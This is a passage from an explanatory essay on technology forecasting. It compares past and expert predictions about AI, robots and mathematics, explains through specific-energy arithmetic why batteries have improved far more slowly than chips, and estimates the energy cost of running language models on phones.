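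Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The samples are small, and people who choose to work on AGI probably already believe that it is coming, so their shorter dates may reflect the beliefs they started with more than what they learned in the field.

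Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that there is still reason to doubt experts' dates. Experts disagree widely, and many of their past predictions were false. Psychological research also suggests that it is very hard to become good at this kind of forecasting. One reason is that forecasters get almost no feedback, since someone who predicts a date thirty years away may retire before finding out whether it was right.

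But the habit of saying "twenty years" doesn't show that today's dates are wrong. Someone who said in 2010 that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting 2026–2035, and several current forecasts fall in that range. Most of the 95 dates were still in the future when Armstrong and Sotala wrote, so they could show that forecasters disagreed but not yet which were right.

### Brooks and "no earlier than"

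Brooks has worked in AI for fifty years, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review it every year until 2050. In most entries, he predicts that something will not happen before a given year ("no earlier than"). In a few, he also gives a year by which it will happen, and in some he writes "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

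Brooks found in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that his 2018 predictions had held up well, but that overall he had been "a little too optimistic". He thinks many readers in 2018 found him very pessimistic. In July, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he settled seven more predictions early, some with dates as late as 2028, because he saw no chance of anyone beating those dates.

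His entries on robots for homes and care have aged like this:

| Prediction from 2018 | No earlier than | Brooks's verdict in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No laboratory demonstration yet |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
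| A robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration 2025, in use 2028 | No plausible demonstration |

Brooks says that videos of humanoid robots at home usually show film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. He attributes the lack of care robots partly to funding. In 2018 he expected the coming shortage of carers to push governments and other funders to pay for the basic research, but they did not.

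This is good evidence against predictions that such robots would arrive by the mid-2020s. It is weaker evidence that Brooks knows when they will arrive, because a "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens early. If care robots arrive in 2060, "no earlier than 2028" will still be correct. Brooks writes that his dates for home robots on sale are "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated one, but a delay can't make them wrong. He takes more of a risk when he adds a "by" date. He had expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, but both companies that offer them have paused their flights.

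He has also reinterpreted some of his predictions. He predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and he originally meant cars that need no human help. He now also counts services like Waymo's, in which remote staff can give a car instructions when it has trouble. This makes it easier to prove him wrong, but he still expects to be right because Waymo was aiming for only ten cities in 2026.

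The same leniency would probably count against Brooks on his prediction that no driverless taxi service will let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within part of one city, before 2032. Waymo arguably offers that already, if remote helpers are allowed. Brooks calls his treatment of such cases "hemming and hawing", and argues that he should get credit when companies deliver something other than what they promised.

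Brooks's verdict on large language models is more doubtful. In 2018 he predicted that a widely accepted "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as that next big thing, though he admits he had no idea what it would be. But he also explains in his scorecard that language models use the same kind of deep neural network with many more layers. They are deep learning's greatest success so far, so they are an odd example of something beyond it. Kurzweil and Brooks expected very different futures, but both have graded their own predictions generously.

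### Mathematics came early

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics". Their median probabilities were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. One is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

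On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. The median expert had given this event a one-in-five chance of happening by 2030, and it happened within about fourteen months of that forecast.

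A single result like this can't show that 20% was a bad estimate, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. LEAP will officially score the question using reports from the Clay Institute, whose rules for a solution require publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland says he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

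The waiting period for the Riemann proof can't end before late 2028. Unless the institute reports a solution before its conditions are met, LEAP's official answer for 2027 will be "no". Experts who gave low probabilities will then score well, even though the event they were forecasting has already happened in the ordinary sense.

The experts' reasons are more informative than their percentages. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* quotes a mathematician who wrote that the AI of the day did not seem capable of "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Several others thought a solution would need entirely new kinds of AI, but Claude is a large language model, the kind of system they had ruled out. Many of those who gave high percentages relied on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might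 do so within a year and a half. He was talking about his own company's project, but as a date for AI in general, his forecast was off by at most about four months. Despite his obvious commercial interest, he was a better guide on this question than the median expert.

Others on the panel reasoned from history. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and some of the rest had been open for more than a century. Forecasting from past progress is normally sensible, but this record reflects how fast humans solve such problems and is little help in predicting how fast AI will.

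In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They distinguished "grind", progress that comes from more work and money, from "insight", which needs an unexpected idea. They thought people were quite good at predicting grind and bad at predicting insight. AI may have made this distinction less clear, because a machine that can try and check a great many ideas turns part of the search for insight into grind.

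*When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is a stricter question on the forecasting site Metaculus. It requires an AI that works on its own and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The 17 people who answered gave a median date of December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude for much of the way, so the Riemann proof may not qualify, but December 2035 now looks late for one that does.

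Forecasts about programming went out of date even faster. METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that any model could complete with 80% success were 1.5 hours long. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

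On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that more than seven months of the year remained. Some respondents may have seen the new result before answering, in which case the others' forecasts could have been even lower.

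The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. The May figure was less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours, and the record had just doubled in a single update. Progress that comes in such jumps is hard to extrapolate, but it would have to slow sharply for eight-hour tasks to take until 2030.

### Too fast for products, too slow for proofs?

These cases suggest that people expect physical products too early, but expect AI to take longer than it does to master mental tasks whose answers a computer can check. A plausible reason is that an AI system can attempt a proof or a program thousands of times and learn immediately which attempts worked, while a care robot has to work safely around frail people in cluttered rooms, and each trial takes considerable time.

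The part about automatic checking seems essential, because many forecasts about mental work were far too early. In 1950, Alan Turing expected machines to pass his conversation test 30% of the time by 2000, the year Good later gave for his ultraintelligent machine. Kurzweil's forecasts for speech recognition and translation were also years too early. No simple program can decide whether a conversation is convincing or a translation is good. In chess, where a program can determine the winner from the rules, Kurzweil's forecast was slightly late. He predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998, and one did so in 1997.

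Rockets are the best exception on the physical side. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when Brooks wrote his list, and 582 times by January 2026. He calculates that the total grew 38% a year for eight years, and says he did not foresee it. At that rate the total doubles about every two years and two months, close to the pace of Moore's law. The comparison overstates the progress in rocketry, because the total started small and counts launches rather than improvements in the rocket. Still, the growth shows that a physical technology can spread very quickly once a design works. SpaceX's newer rocket, Starship, had not reached orbit by January 2026, and Brooks had been too optimistic about it. The difficulty may therefore lie less in physical technology itself than in getting a new kind of machine to work for the first time.

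Some delays had little to do with technology. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, partly because the government withdrew its subsidies. Kurzweil expected most meetings and lessons to be remote by 2019. The software existed by then, but most people preferred to meet in person until the 2020 pandemic forced them online.

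A bigger problem for the pattern is that different people made the forecasts at different times. Most of the forecasts that were too fast came from an enthusiast writing in the 1990s and from AI pioneers before him. Those that were too slow came from a cautious panel in 2025 and 2026, just as AI was speeding up. Perhaps enthusiasts always expect progress too soon and panels always expect it too late, whatever the subject.

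LEAP has run a fairer test by asking the same experts both kinds of question. They also forecast what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide. The share was about 0.27% at the end of 2024, and the experts' median forecast was 7.3% for 2027 and 20% for 2030. To reach 7.3%, the share would have to triple every year. Mayland assumed it would only double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because a company has to build the cars and win over the regulators in one city after another. If the experts turn out to have overestimated driverless taxis and underestimated progress in mathematics, general caution can't explain both errors.

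## Why have batteries improved so much more slowly than chips?

People who doubt that progress in computing will spread to everything else often point to batteries. Ashutosh Jogalekar, a chemist who writes about the history of science, used them to argue against Kurzweil in Scientific American's *Moore's Law and battery technology*. He objected to futurists who imagine "an entire universe governed by Moore's Law-type exponential progress". He argued that a technology might not follow that law because it involves a system more complex than people realize, as with medicine and the brain, or because physics and chemistry limit it more than people realize, as with batteries.

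To explain the physics, he quoted Fred Schlachter, a retired physicist from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who also made the argument in a 2012 article for the American Physical Society. Electrons take up no space in a processor, so the size of a chip's parts depends on how finely a factory can print them. The ions that carry charge inside a battery take up space, and the chemical reaction fixes the voltage. Schlachter concluded that only a change of chemistry can improve a battery's capacity significantly.

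### Why shrinking works for a chip

A chip handles information as bits, and a small charge can represent a bit as well as a large one, as long as the circuit can tell the bit's two states apart. *Neuromorphic engineering*, a review of brain-like computing, explains that smaller transistors need less charge to switch, so they switch faster and waste less energy as heat. Engineers could therefore keep shrinking transistors for decades and gain both speed and efficiency each time. The first microprocessors of the early 1970s had 2,300 transistors, and a modern graphics processor has 200 billion, almost 90 million times as many.

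A battery stores energy, and a smaller battery stores less. In a charged lithium-ion battery, lithium sits between sheets of carbon in the negative electrode. When the battery discharges, each lithium atom gives up an electron, which does useful work as it travels through the phone or motor. The remaining lithium ion crosses a liquid electrolyte to the positive electrode. Finkelstein, Ricci and colleagues (2024) explain in *How lithium-ion batteries work conceptually* that this releases energy because the positive electrode holds lithium more tightly than the carbon does. Each electron that does work requires a lithium atom, as well as other atoms in both electrodes to hold the lithium.

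This puts a ceiling on specific energy, the energy stored per unit of mass. *Advanced High Energy Density Secondary Batteries with Multi‐Electron Reaction Materials* derives the ceiling from the energy of the reaction and the mass of the reactants. In watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg), it comes to:

specific energy = nFV / (3.6M)

- n is the number of electrons that move each time the reaction happens once.
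- F is the Faraday constant, the charge on one mole of electrons, about 96,485 coulombs.
- V is the voltage.
- M is the mass in grams of one mole of all the reactants together.
- 3.6 converts joules per gram into watt-hours per kilogram.

Many electric cars and grid storage systems, for example, use batteries that pair lithium iron phosphate with graphite. One lithium atom moves from six carbon atoms to one unit of iron phosphate, so n is 1. The cell produces about 3.3 volts, and the reactants weigh about 230 grams per mole (72 for the carbon and 158 for the lithium iron phosphate). The reaction releases 96,485 × 3.3, or about 318,000 joules per mole. Dividing by 230 and then by 3.6 gives about 385 Wh/kg.

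Only 7 of those 230 grams are lithium. The other 97% of the mass is there to hold it.

Nothing in the formula improves with miniaturisation. F is a constant of nature, and V is a few volts for any practical pair of materials. M can fall only if chemists find lighter hosts for the lithium, which is already the lightest metal. *Battery metrics* (Lacey, 2023) calls the lithium-oxygen battery the classic "holy grail", with a theoretical specific energy of about 3,500 Wh/kg. The best mass-produced lithium-ion cells hold around 270 Wh/kg. Even an impossible battery made of nothing but lithium and oxygen would therefore store only about 13 times as much energy per kilogram as these cells, an improvement of less than four doublings, which chips achieve in under eight years.

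Petrol holds about 13,000 Wh/kg, but only because a car takes oxygen from the air. A kilogram of petrol burns with about 3.5 kilograms of oxygen, and if the car had to carry that too, the figure would drop to roughly 2,900. Researchers hoped that lithium batteries could also take oxygen from the air. Schlachter recalls a 2009 symposium at IBM whose message was that there was no fundamental obstacle to batteries with ten times the energy content. At the 2012 meeting in the same series, the optimism had "all but vanished". Lacey thinks interest fell partly because air also contains nitrogen, carbon dioxide and water, which such a battery would have to tolerate. Carrying a tank of pure oxygen instead would have added enough weight to remove most of the advantage.

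### Why real cells hold much less

Commercial lithium iron phosphate cells store about 160 Wh/kg, and whole packs about 135 (Frith, Lacey and Ulissi, 2023, *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries*). The pack figure is about a third of the theoretical 385 Wh/kg. Most of the loss comes from parts that store no energy, such as the metal foils that collect current, the separator between the electrodes, the electrolyte and the casing. Together they can make up half or more of a cell's weight. The pack adds a frame, cooling and electronics.

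Engineers can cut this dead weight by making the electrodes thicker, so that each layer of foil carries more active material. But Liu, Jamadon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engineering constraints in rechargeable batteries from material performance to full cell validation* that the time ions need to cross an electrode grows with the square of its thickness. If the thickness doubles, ions take about four times as long to cross, so the battery charges more slowly or leaves some of its material unused. Shrinking a transistor made it faster and cooler, whereas increasing a battery's capacity often makes it slower, shorter-lived or less safe.

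Schlachter's conclusion that only new chemistry helps was too strong, though, because better packaging helps too. Nickel-based cells have about twice the theoretical energy density (energy per unit of volume) of iron phosphate cells, but they overheat more dangerously. Some manufacturers therefore use thousands of small cells, and usually limit charging to less than full so that the pack lasts longer. Iron phosphate is more stable, so Chinese manufacturers such as BYD and CATL can put large cells straight into the pack without dividing it into modules. Frith and colleagues calculate that cells then account for 64% of the pack's volume, compared with 35–40% in a standard pack. A pack of the same size can therefore hold at least 60% more cell volume, using a chemistry from the 1990s. A second gain of that size is impossible, because the cells would need more than 100% of the pack's volume.

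### Thirty years of compound growth

Anything that doubles every two years doubles fifteen times in thirty years and ends up about 33,000 times larger. Over the same period, something that grows 5% a year ends up 4.3 times larger, and something that grows 8% a year ends up 10 times larger.

The battery figures in that range are probably too generous. Battery University's *Battery Breakthroughs* reports that lithium-ion capacity grew 8% a year for two decades and has grown more slowly since. Physics Today's *Can battery technology advance rapidly to “transform the prosperity of the world”?* (2014) covers a dispute that year in which the former US energy secretary Steven Chu put routine progress at 5–10% a year, while the Wall Street Journal columnist Christopher Mims said that even a good year brought "just a few percent".

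The record of energy stored per unit weight supports Mims. Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, found that the specific energy of the best commercial cells rose from about 80 Wh/kg in 1991 to just over 250 in 2018, or about 4.3% a year. Frith and colleagues give a higher figure for Sony's first cell, 120 Wh/kg, and 270 or more for 2023, or about 2.6% a year. Over thirty years, specific energy would grow by a factor of about 3.5 at the first rate and 2.2 at the second. Energy density, which is measured by volume, grew slightly faster in both accounts. Battery University's 8% may refer to the capacity of a cell of fixed size, since specific energy growing at that rate from 80 Wh/kg would have passed 370 after two decades.

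Batteries look even worse over a longer period. The website Big Think calculates that a Tesla battery stores about six times as much charge per pound as the lead-acid battery of a 1920 electric car, while the fastest supercomputer of 2021 was about 100 trillion times as powerful as ENIAC, the fastest computer of 1945. The comparison is unfair because it uses the total power of an enormous machine but the charge in only one pound of battery, though a sixfold gain in a century is still less than 2% a year.

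Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy and technology, argues that batteries have improved at a normal pace and that chips are the exception. In *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he blames Moore's law for raising expectations about everything else and lists how fast other basic technologies have improved. The last column below extends each rate over thirty years.

| What improved | Period | Rate per year | Thirty years at that rate |
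|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | 5.6% | 5.4 times |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 2.6% | 2.2 times |
| Fuel economy of new US cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% | 2.1 times |
| US corn yields | Since 1950 | 2% | 1.8 times |
| Efficiency of steam turbine generators | 20th century | 1.5% | 1.6 times |
| Energy needed to make a tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% | 40% less |

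Travel speed improved the fastest of these, but it also levelled off. Ocean liners travelled at about 35 km/h in 1900, and the Boeing 707 flew at 885 km/h in 1958. The Boeing 787 is only a few percent faster than the 707.

Smil gives the rate for chips as 46% a year, based on a doubling every 18 months. That is a continuous rate, which assumes constant compounding (ln 2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.46). Measured from one year to the next, the same growth is 59%. For rates as low as 2%, the two figures are almost the same. The choice of doubling time matters more than the choice of rate. Over thirty years, doubling every 18 months gives a factor of about a million, while doubling every two years gives 33,000. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes 18 months as a stage on the way from one year to two. The rise from 2,300 transistors to 200 billion took about 26 doublings in a little over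 half a century, which also fits two years better.

Smil's list shows convincingly that chips improve unusually fast, but it exaggerates how slowly everything else improves. Several of his measures are efficiencies, which have a hard upper limit. A power station that already turns half its heat into electricity can at most double that share. He also writes that costs outside microchips mostly fall by 1.5 to 3% a year. He explains solar panels as an exception by counting them as part of the electronics revolution, although they produce energy, but batteries are harder to classify that way.

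### Batteries look much better by price

Ziegler and Trancik found that the real price of lithium-ion cells per unit of energy has fallen by about 97% since Sony began selling them in 1991. They undertook the study because individual price series in earlier work implied declines ranging from 4.8% to 23% a year. Researchers had often copied figures from one another, mixed different kinds of cell or failed to adjust for inflation.

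Ziegler and Trancik traced as many figures as they could to their original sources. They collected 25 series of cell prices, converted them to 2018 dollars per kilowatt-hour, and removed those that clearly repeated other series. They then averaged the most reliable ones into one series for cylindrical cells and another for cells of all shapes. They also built a database of 1,716 cell specifications to track performance.

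Between 1992 and 2016, battery prices fell by about 13% a year, both for all cells and for cylindrical cells alone, based on a fit of the logarithm of price against time. In a fit against the total number of cells sold, each doubling of cumulative sales went with a price fall of 20% for all cells and 24% for cylindrical ones. Prices also fitted well against the cumulative number of patents. Because sales, patents and time all rose together, these fits can't show which of them made batteries cheaper.

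Customers also benefit when a battery gets smaller at the same price and capacity, but price per kilowatt-hour doesn't reflect this. Ziegler and Trancik therefore divided the price per kilowatt-hour by the energy density. On this measure, the price fell by 17% a year. They acknowledge that giving capacity and density equal weight was arbitrary. Because they lacked data on market shares, they also had to combine average prices with the density of nearly the best cells on sale. The 17% is therefore a rough estimate and less reliable than the 13%.

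A price that falls 13% a year drops nearly 70-fold over thirty years. That is far less than 33,000-fold, but far more than the two- to fourfold gain in specific energy. The 13% annual fall is also much faster than the averages Ziegler and Trancik cite, which are 4.8% for energy technologies and 6.1% for chemical ones. Whether batteries are a slow technology therefore depends on the use. Price is mainly what matters for storing solar power overnight, while weight matters more for anything that has to carry its own battery.

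More recent prices mostly continue the trend, though they rose this year. The research firm BloombergNEF reported on 1 December 2026 that the average pack cost $117 per kilowatt-hour, up from $111 in 2025. This was only the second annual increase since the firm's records began in 2010, and packs were still 92% cheaper in real terms than in 2010, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). That is an average fall of almost 15% a year.

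The 2026 rise in battery prices had little to do with physics. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*, mentions soaring demand for grid storage and disruptions to trade. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) reports that electric-car packs rose 2% to $104 and storage packs rose 23% to $89. North American buyers paid $145 on average and Chinese buyers $88. Joule Post attributes the gap to tariffs, taxes and the cost of building supply chains at home. BloombergNEF expects the average price to fall again in 2027. In 陆's Chinese business report *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (2026), an executive at the energy company Envision says lithium carbonate, an important raw material, has already dropped from about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000.

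The mass of material in a battery also eventually limits how far its price can fall. If pack prices kept falling 13% a year for another thirty years, they would drop below $2 per kilowatt-hour. At today's 160 Wh/kg, that amount would have to cover more than six kilograms of finished iron phosphate cells. Cheaper ingredients help for a while. Frith and colleagues calculate that, at January 2022 prices, the raw material for a modern nickel-rich electrode cost $54 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $135 for the cobalt-based material in Sony's first cells.

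### Silicon, solid-state and sodium

Several new designs are meant to raise the specific energy of lithium cells, and most of them replace the graphite. Graphite needs six carbon atoms to hold one lithium atom. Pure lithium metal needs no host, and Pasternack, in *Solid-state batteries have been just around the corner for decades*, reports that it raises the storage capacity of the negative electrode about tenfold. The gain for the whole battery is much smaller because the other electrode weighs as much as before. In the worked example above, removing all 72 grams of carbon reduces M from 230 to 158, which raises the ceiling from 385 to about 560 Wh/kg at the same voltage, an improvement of less than 50%.

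Silicon is the most modest replacement for graphite and the furthest along in development. Manufacturers already blend a few percent of silicon oxide into the graphite of high-energy cells, including some that reach 270 Wh/kg. In 2023, Frith and colleagues expected high-silicon electrodes to yield benefits in five to ten years.

Solid-state batteries replace most or all of the liquid electrolyte with a solid, which should make lithium metal safer to use. The highest independently measured energy density for a product made in any quantity seems to be 381 Wh/kg, from the Taiwanese company ProLogium. Popa (2026), in *China wants solid-state batteries in use by 2030*, reports that the testing firm TÜV Rheinland measured it and that ProLogium makes about 6,000 packs a year. Popa says 381 Wh/kg is roughly 30% more than the cells in most electric cars hold, though it is about 50% more than the 250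 Wh/kg that Pasternack gives for typical cells. Chinese companies have also begun to ship semisolid cells, which keep some of the liquid.

QuantumScape, which makes cells on a pilot line in California, claims an energy density of 301 Wh/kg, and Factorial Energy, whose cells Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis are testing in vehicles, claims 391. CATL, the world's largest maker of electric-car batteries, has moved to larger, 20-amp-hour test cells and is aiming for 500 Wh/kg, according to Johnson (2026) in *CATL pushes ahead with 20 Ah solid-state EV batteries*. BYD plans its first car with a solid-state battery for 2027, according to Johnson (2026) in *BYD is 'leading' the solid-state battery race*.

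There are good reasons to discount such dates. Hawkins (2026), in *Solid-State Production Timelines*, compared the promises of five leading programmes, including Toyota's and QuantumScape's, with what they had shown by September 2026. All five had working cells in a laboratory or a test vehicle, but none was making them for sale on a full-scale factory line, and the promised years "keep moving". Robin Zeng, CATL's chairman, rated the technology at four on a scale where nine means ready for vehicle production. He thought there was very little chance of putting it into a million cars before 2030, the year by which the Chinese government wants large-scale use. Popa (2026), in *The company that just opened America's newest battery plant*, reports that LG Energy Solution, a South Korean rival, expects solid-state batteries in smartphones long before cars because large cells are harder to make.

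One reason is that a solid electrolyte can't flow into gaps the way a liquid one can. Gaps form when lithium leaves the metal electrode faster than the remaining metal can fill the space. Liu and colleagues explain that the current then crowds into the remaining contact area, so losing half the contact doubles the average current density there. Manufacturers can press the layers together, but the clamps add weight.

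Some claims are also outright false. Donut Lab, a Finnish start-up, announced a solid-state cell with about double the usual energy density. In June 2026, the battery researcher Ryan Hughes and outside experts presented evidence that it was a good lithium-ion cell with liquid inside. Tim Holme, QuantumScape's technology chief, told Pasternack that he sees a headline about a battery breakthrough roughly once a week, and that "approximately zero of those have come true".

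If CATL does reach 500 Wh/kg, that will be less than one doubling from today's best mass-produced cells.

Sodium cells are already in cars, but they help with cost and supply more than with weight. Sodium is far more abundant than lithium, but its ions are larger and heavier. Joule Post's *Sodium-Ion Batteries Hit 175 Wh/kg and 10,000 Cycles* (2026) reports that CATL's sodium cell powers the Changan Nevo A06, the first mass-produced passenger car with this chemistry. At 175 Wh/kg, the cell roughly matches lithium iron phosphate cells. CATL claims it lasts more than 10,000 charging cycles.

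The International Energy Agency finds that sodium-ion cells can't undercut lithium iron phosphate at current lithium prices, and in 2025 their output was less than 1% of lithium-ion's. CATL is investing $742 million to expand production (Qi, 2026, *China’s CATL bets big on sodium-ion batteries amid lithium volatility*) and planned to put sodium cells into 10,000 to 20,000 electric vehicles this year (Li, 2026, *CATL turns sodium-ion batteries into lithium hedge for EVs and grid storage*). In June, CATL (2026) forecast that total shipments of its sodium storage system would reach one gigawatt-hour by the end of the year. By comparison, the world used 492 gigawatt-hours of lithium-ion batteries in 2021.

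### What batteries prove about Kurzweil

Jogalekar is right that batteries don't follow Moore's law. This counts against Kurzweil's 2001 claim that accelerating returns apply to all of technology, at least when progress is measured by energy per kilogram. Price, which Jogalekar does not discuss, supports Kurzweil's claim better. A steady fall of 13% a year is exponential progress and halves the price about every five years. But this fall came while annual sales of cells grew more than ten-thousandfold, and sales can't keep growing that fast for long.

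Kurzweil's narrower version of 2010, which covers only information technologies, survives the example, because a battery isn't one.

Jogalekar's remarks on neuroscience are more relevant than battery progress to whether machines will soon out-think people. He suspected that after a burst of mapping the brain's connections, researchers would struggle for a long time to reproduce what the brain does. This was a serious objection to Kurzweil's route to AI, which relied on detailed brain scans to supply the software. But developers built large language models without a map of the brain, so the difficulty Jogalekar expected did not hold them back.

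Batteries show that more intelligence would bring limited gains in some fields. A superintelligent chemist could not change the Faraday constant or make lithium lighter, and even the lithium-oxygen limit is only 13 times the specific energy of today's cells. Such a chemist could still search for better materials, and might help even more with manufacturing, because the delays in the five programmes Hawkins compared came mainly from scaling up production rather than from cell chemistry.

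## What does battery life limit when AI runs on phones and robots?

A device's battery life is its stored energy divided by the average power it draws. A 19 watt-hour (Wh) phone battery lasts about 24 hours at 0.8 watts (W). Because batteries improve by only a few percent a year, a phone can run much longer only if it draws less power or carries a bigger battery.

Current phones are close to that example. According to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026), the iPhone 18 Pro Max's battery holds 5,391 milliamp-hours, or about 21 Wh at a typical 3.9 volts. Apple advertises up to 30 hours of use per charge, which implies an average power draw of about 0.7 W. The smaller iPhone 18 Pro's battery holds about 16 Wh, only 1.7% more than the previous year's model.

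### Why phones still need charging every day

Chips now do far more work with the same energy. From the 1940s to 2000, the number of calculations a computer running at full speed could do per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years, a total gain of more than ten billion times. This is called Koomey's law, after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. Koomey and the chip engineer Samuel Naffziger wrote in *Electronic Design* that the doubling time then lengthened to about 2.6 years. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, found a doubling time of 2.29 years for high-performance computers between 2008 and 2023.

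Even at the slower rate, doubling every 2.6 years, efficiency grows about 14-fold in a decade. If a phone did only the calculations phones did ten years ago, and used energy for nothing else, a battery that used to last a day would last about two weeks.

Calculating is only part of what a phone does. The display, the radios and the processor dominate its power draw, according to *A Methodology to Assess Power Modeling in Energy-Aware Federated Learning* (2026). The screen has to be bright enough to read, and the radio signal has to reach the nearest mast, however small the transistors are. If the processor used a third of a phone's energy, cutting its use to zero would make the battery last only 50% longer.

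A phone uses some of its energy on work the owner never sees. The science reporter Intagliata described a 2015 study of Android phones in which nearly half the battery drain occurred while the screen was off, as the phones ran background updates and communicated with phone masts. *Smartphone Energy Drain in the Wild*, a Purdue University doctoral thesis, found that maintaining the cellular connection alone took 12.5% of a phone's daily energy.

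More demanding software also uses up the energy saved by better efficiency. Prieto and colleagues found that the speed of large computers doubled every 1.85 years, while their efficiency doubled only every 2.29. Their power draw must therefore have doubled roughly every ten years, even though each calculation used less energy. A phone's power draw can't grow like that, but phone makers have still used most of the gains for faster processors, better screens and slimmer cases, since most people are used to charging overnight. Scientific American's *Batteries Have Gotten Better, but There's Still Room for Improvement* estimates that a modern iPhone battery could probably run a 1995 phone for a year.

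Phones and laptops have also saved energy by using less power when idle. Koomey and Naffziger pointed out that most computers run at full speed only 1–2% of the time, so engineers could save a lot by switching off idle parts. Counting idle time, the efficiency of AMD's laptop chips doubled about every 1.7 years between 2008 and 2016, close to the old pace. Koomey and Naffziger warned that these savings would run out as idle power approached zero. Running a language model reduces the savings further, because it keeps the processor and memory busy for as long as it is generating text.

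### What a language model costs a phone

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the phone has to read the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) from memory. Even after compression, a model with three billion parameters may require the phone to read 1–3 gigabytes per token. Moving that data takes energy, and memory speed limits how fast the phone can generate text.

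A widely used estimate in *MobileLLM* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, assumes that a language model uses 0.1 joules per token for every billion parameters. A model with seven billion parameters would then use 0.7 joules per token, or 7 W at ten tokens a second. The paper puts a full iPhone battery at about 50,000 joules (14 Wh), enough to run the model for just under two hours.

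The arithmetic is right, but the 0.1-joule figure comes from papers published in 2012 and 2016, before such models existed. The paper also wrongly states that every 64 tokens drain 0.2% of the battery. At 0.7 joules per token, 64 tokens use about 45 joules, or 0.09%.

Newer measurements support the estimate fairly well. Krause (2026), in *Millie 2*, ran a model with 177 billion parameters on an unplugged iPhone 18 Pro. The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only a small part of itself for each token, in this case about 6.7 billion parameters. The whole model is several times too big for the phone's memory, but the parts not in use can stay in storage. In an hour, the phone generated 29,001 tokens, roughly 20,000 words, and the battery fell from 75% to 40%.

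A drop of 35 percentage points in the charge of a 16 Wh battery is about 5.5 Wh. That gives an average of 5.5 W and 0.7 joules per token, including power for the screen at low brightness. The phone reports its charge in steps of five points, so the true figures could be about 15% higher or lower. At this rate, a full battery would last nearly three hours.

| Source | Model and phone | Joules per token | Joules per token per billion parameters used |
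|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (estimate) | 7 billion parameters, iPhone | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| *AgentStop* (2026), citing earlier measurements | 2 billion, iPhone 14 Pro | About 0.4 | About 0.2 |
| Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge* | 1.5 billion, Galaxy S24 Ultra | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Krause | 6.7 billion used out of 177 billion, iPhone 18 Pro | About 0.7 | 0.10 |

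The match is partly luck, because the tests used different software and compression. The Samsung figure excludes the screen, which was off, and the energy used to process the prompt. With the test's unusual settings, processing the prompt took 91 seconds per answer and generating the answer took 60. If the phone drew the same power throughout, it used about 0.37 joules per token of the answer, more than twice the figure in the table.

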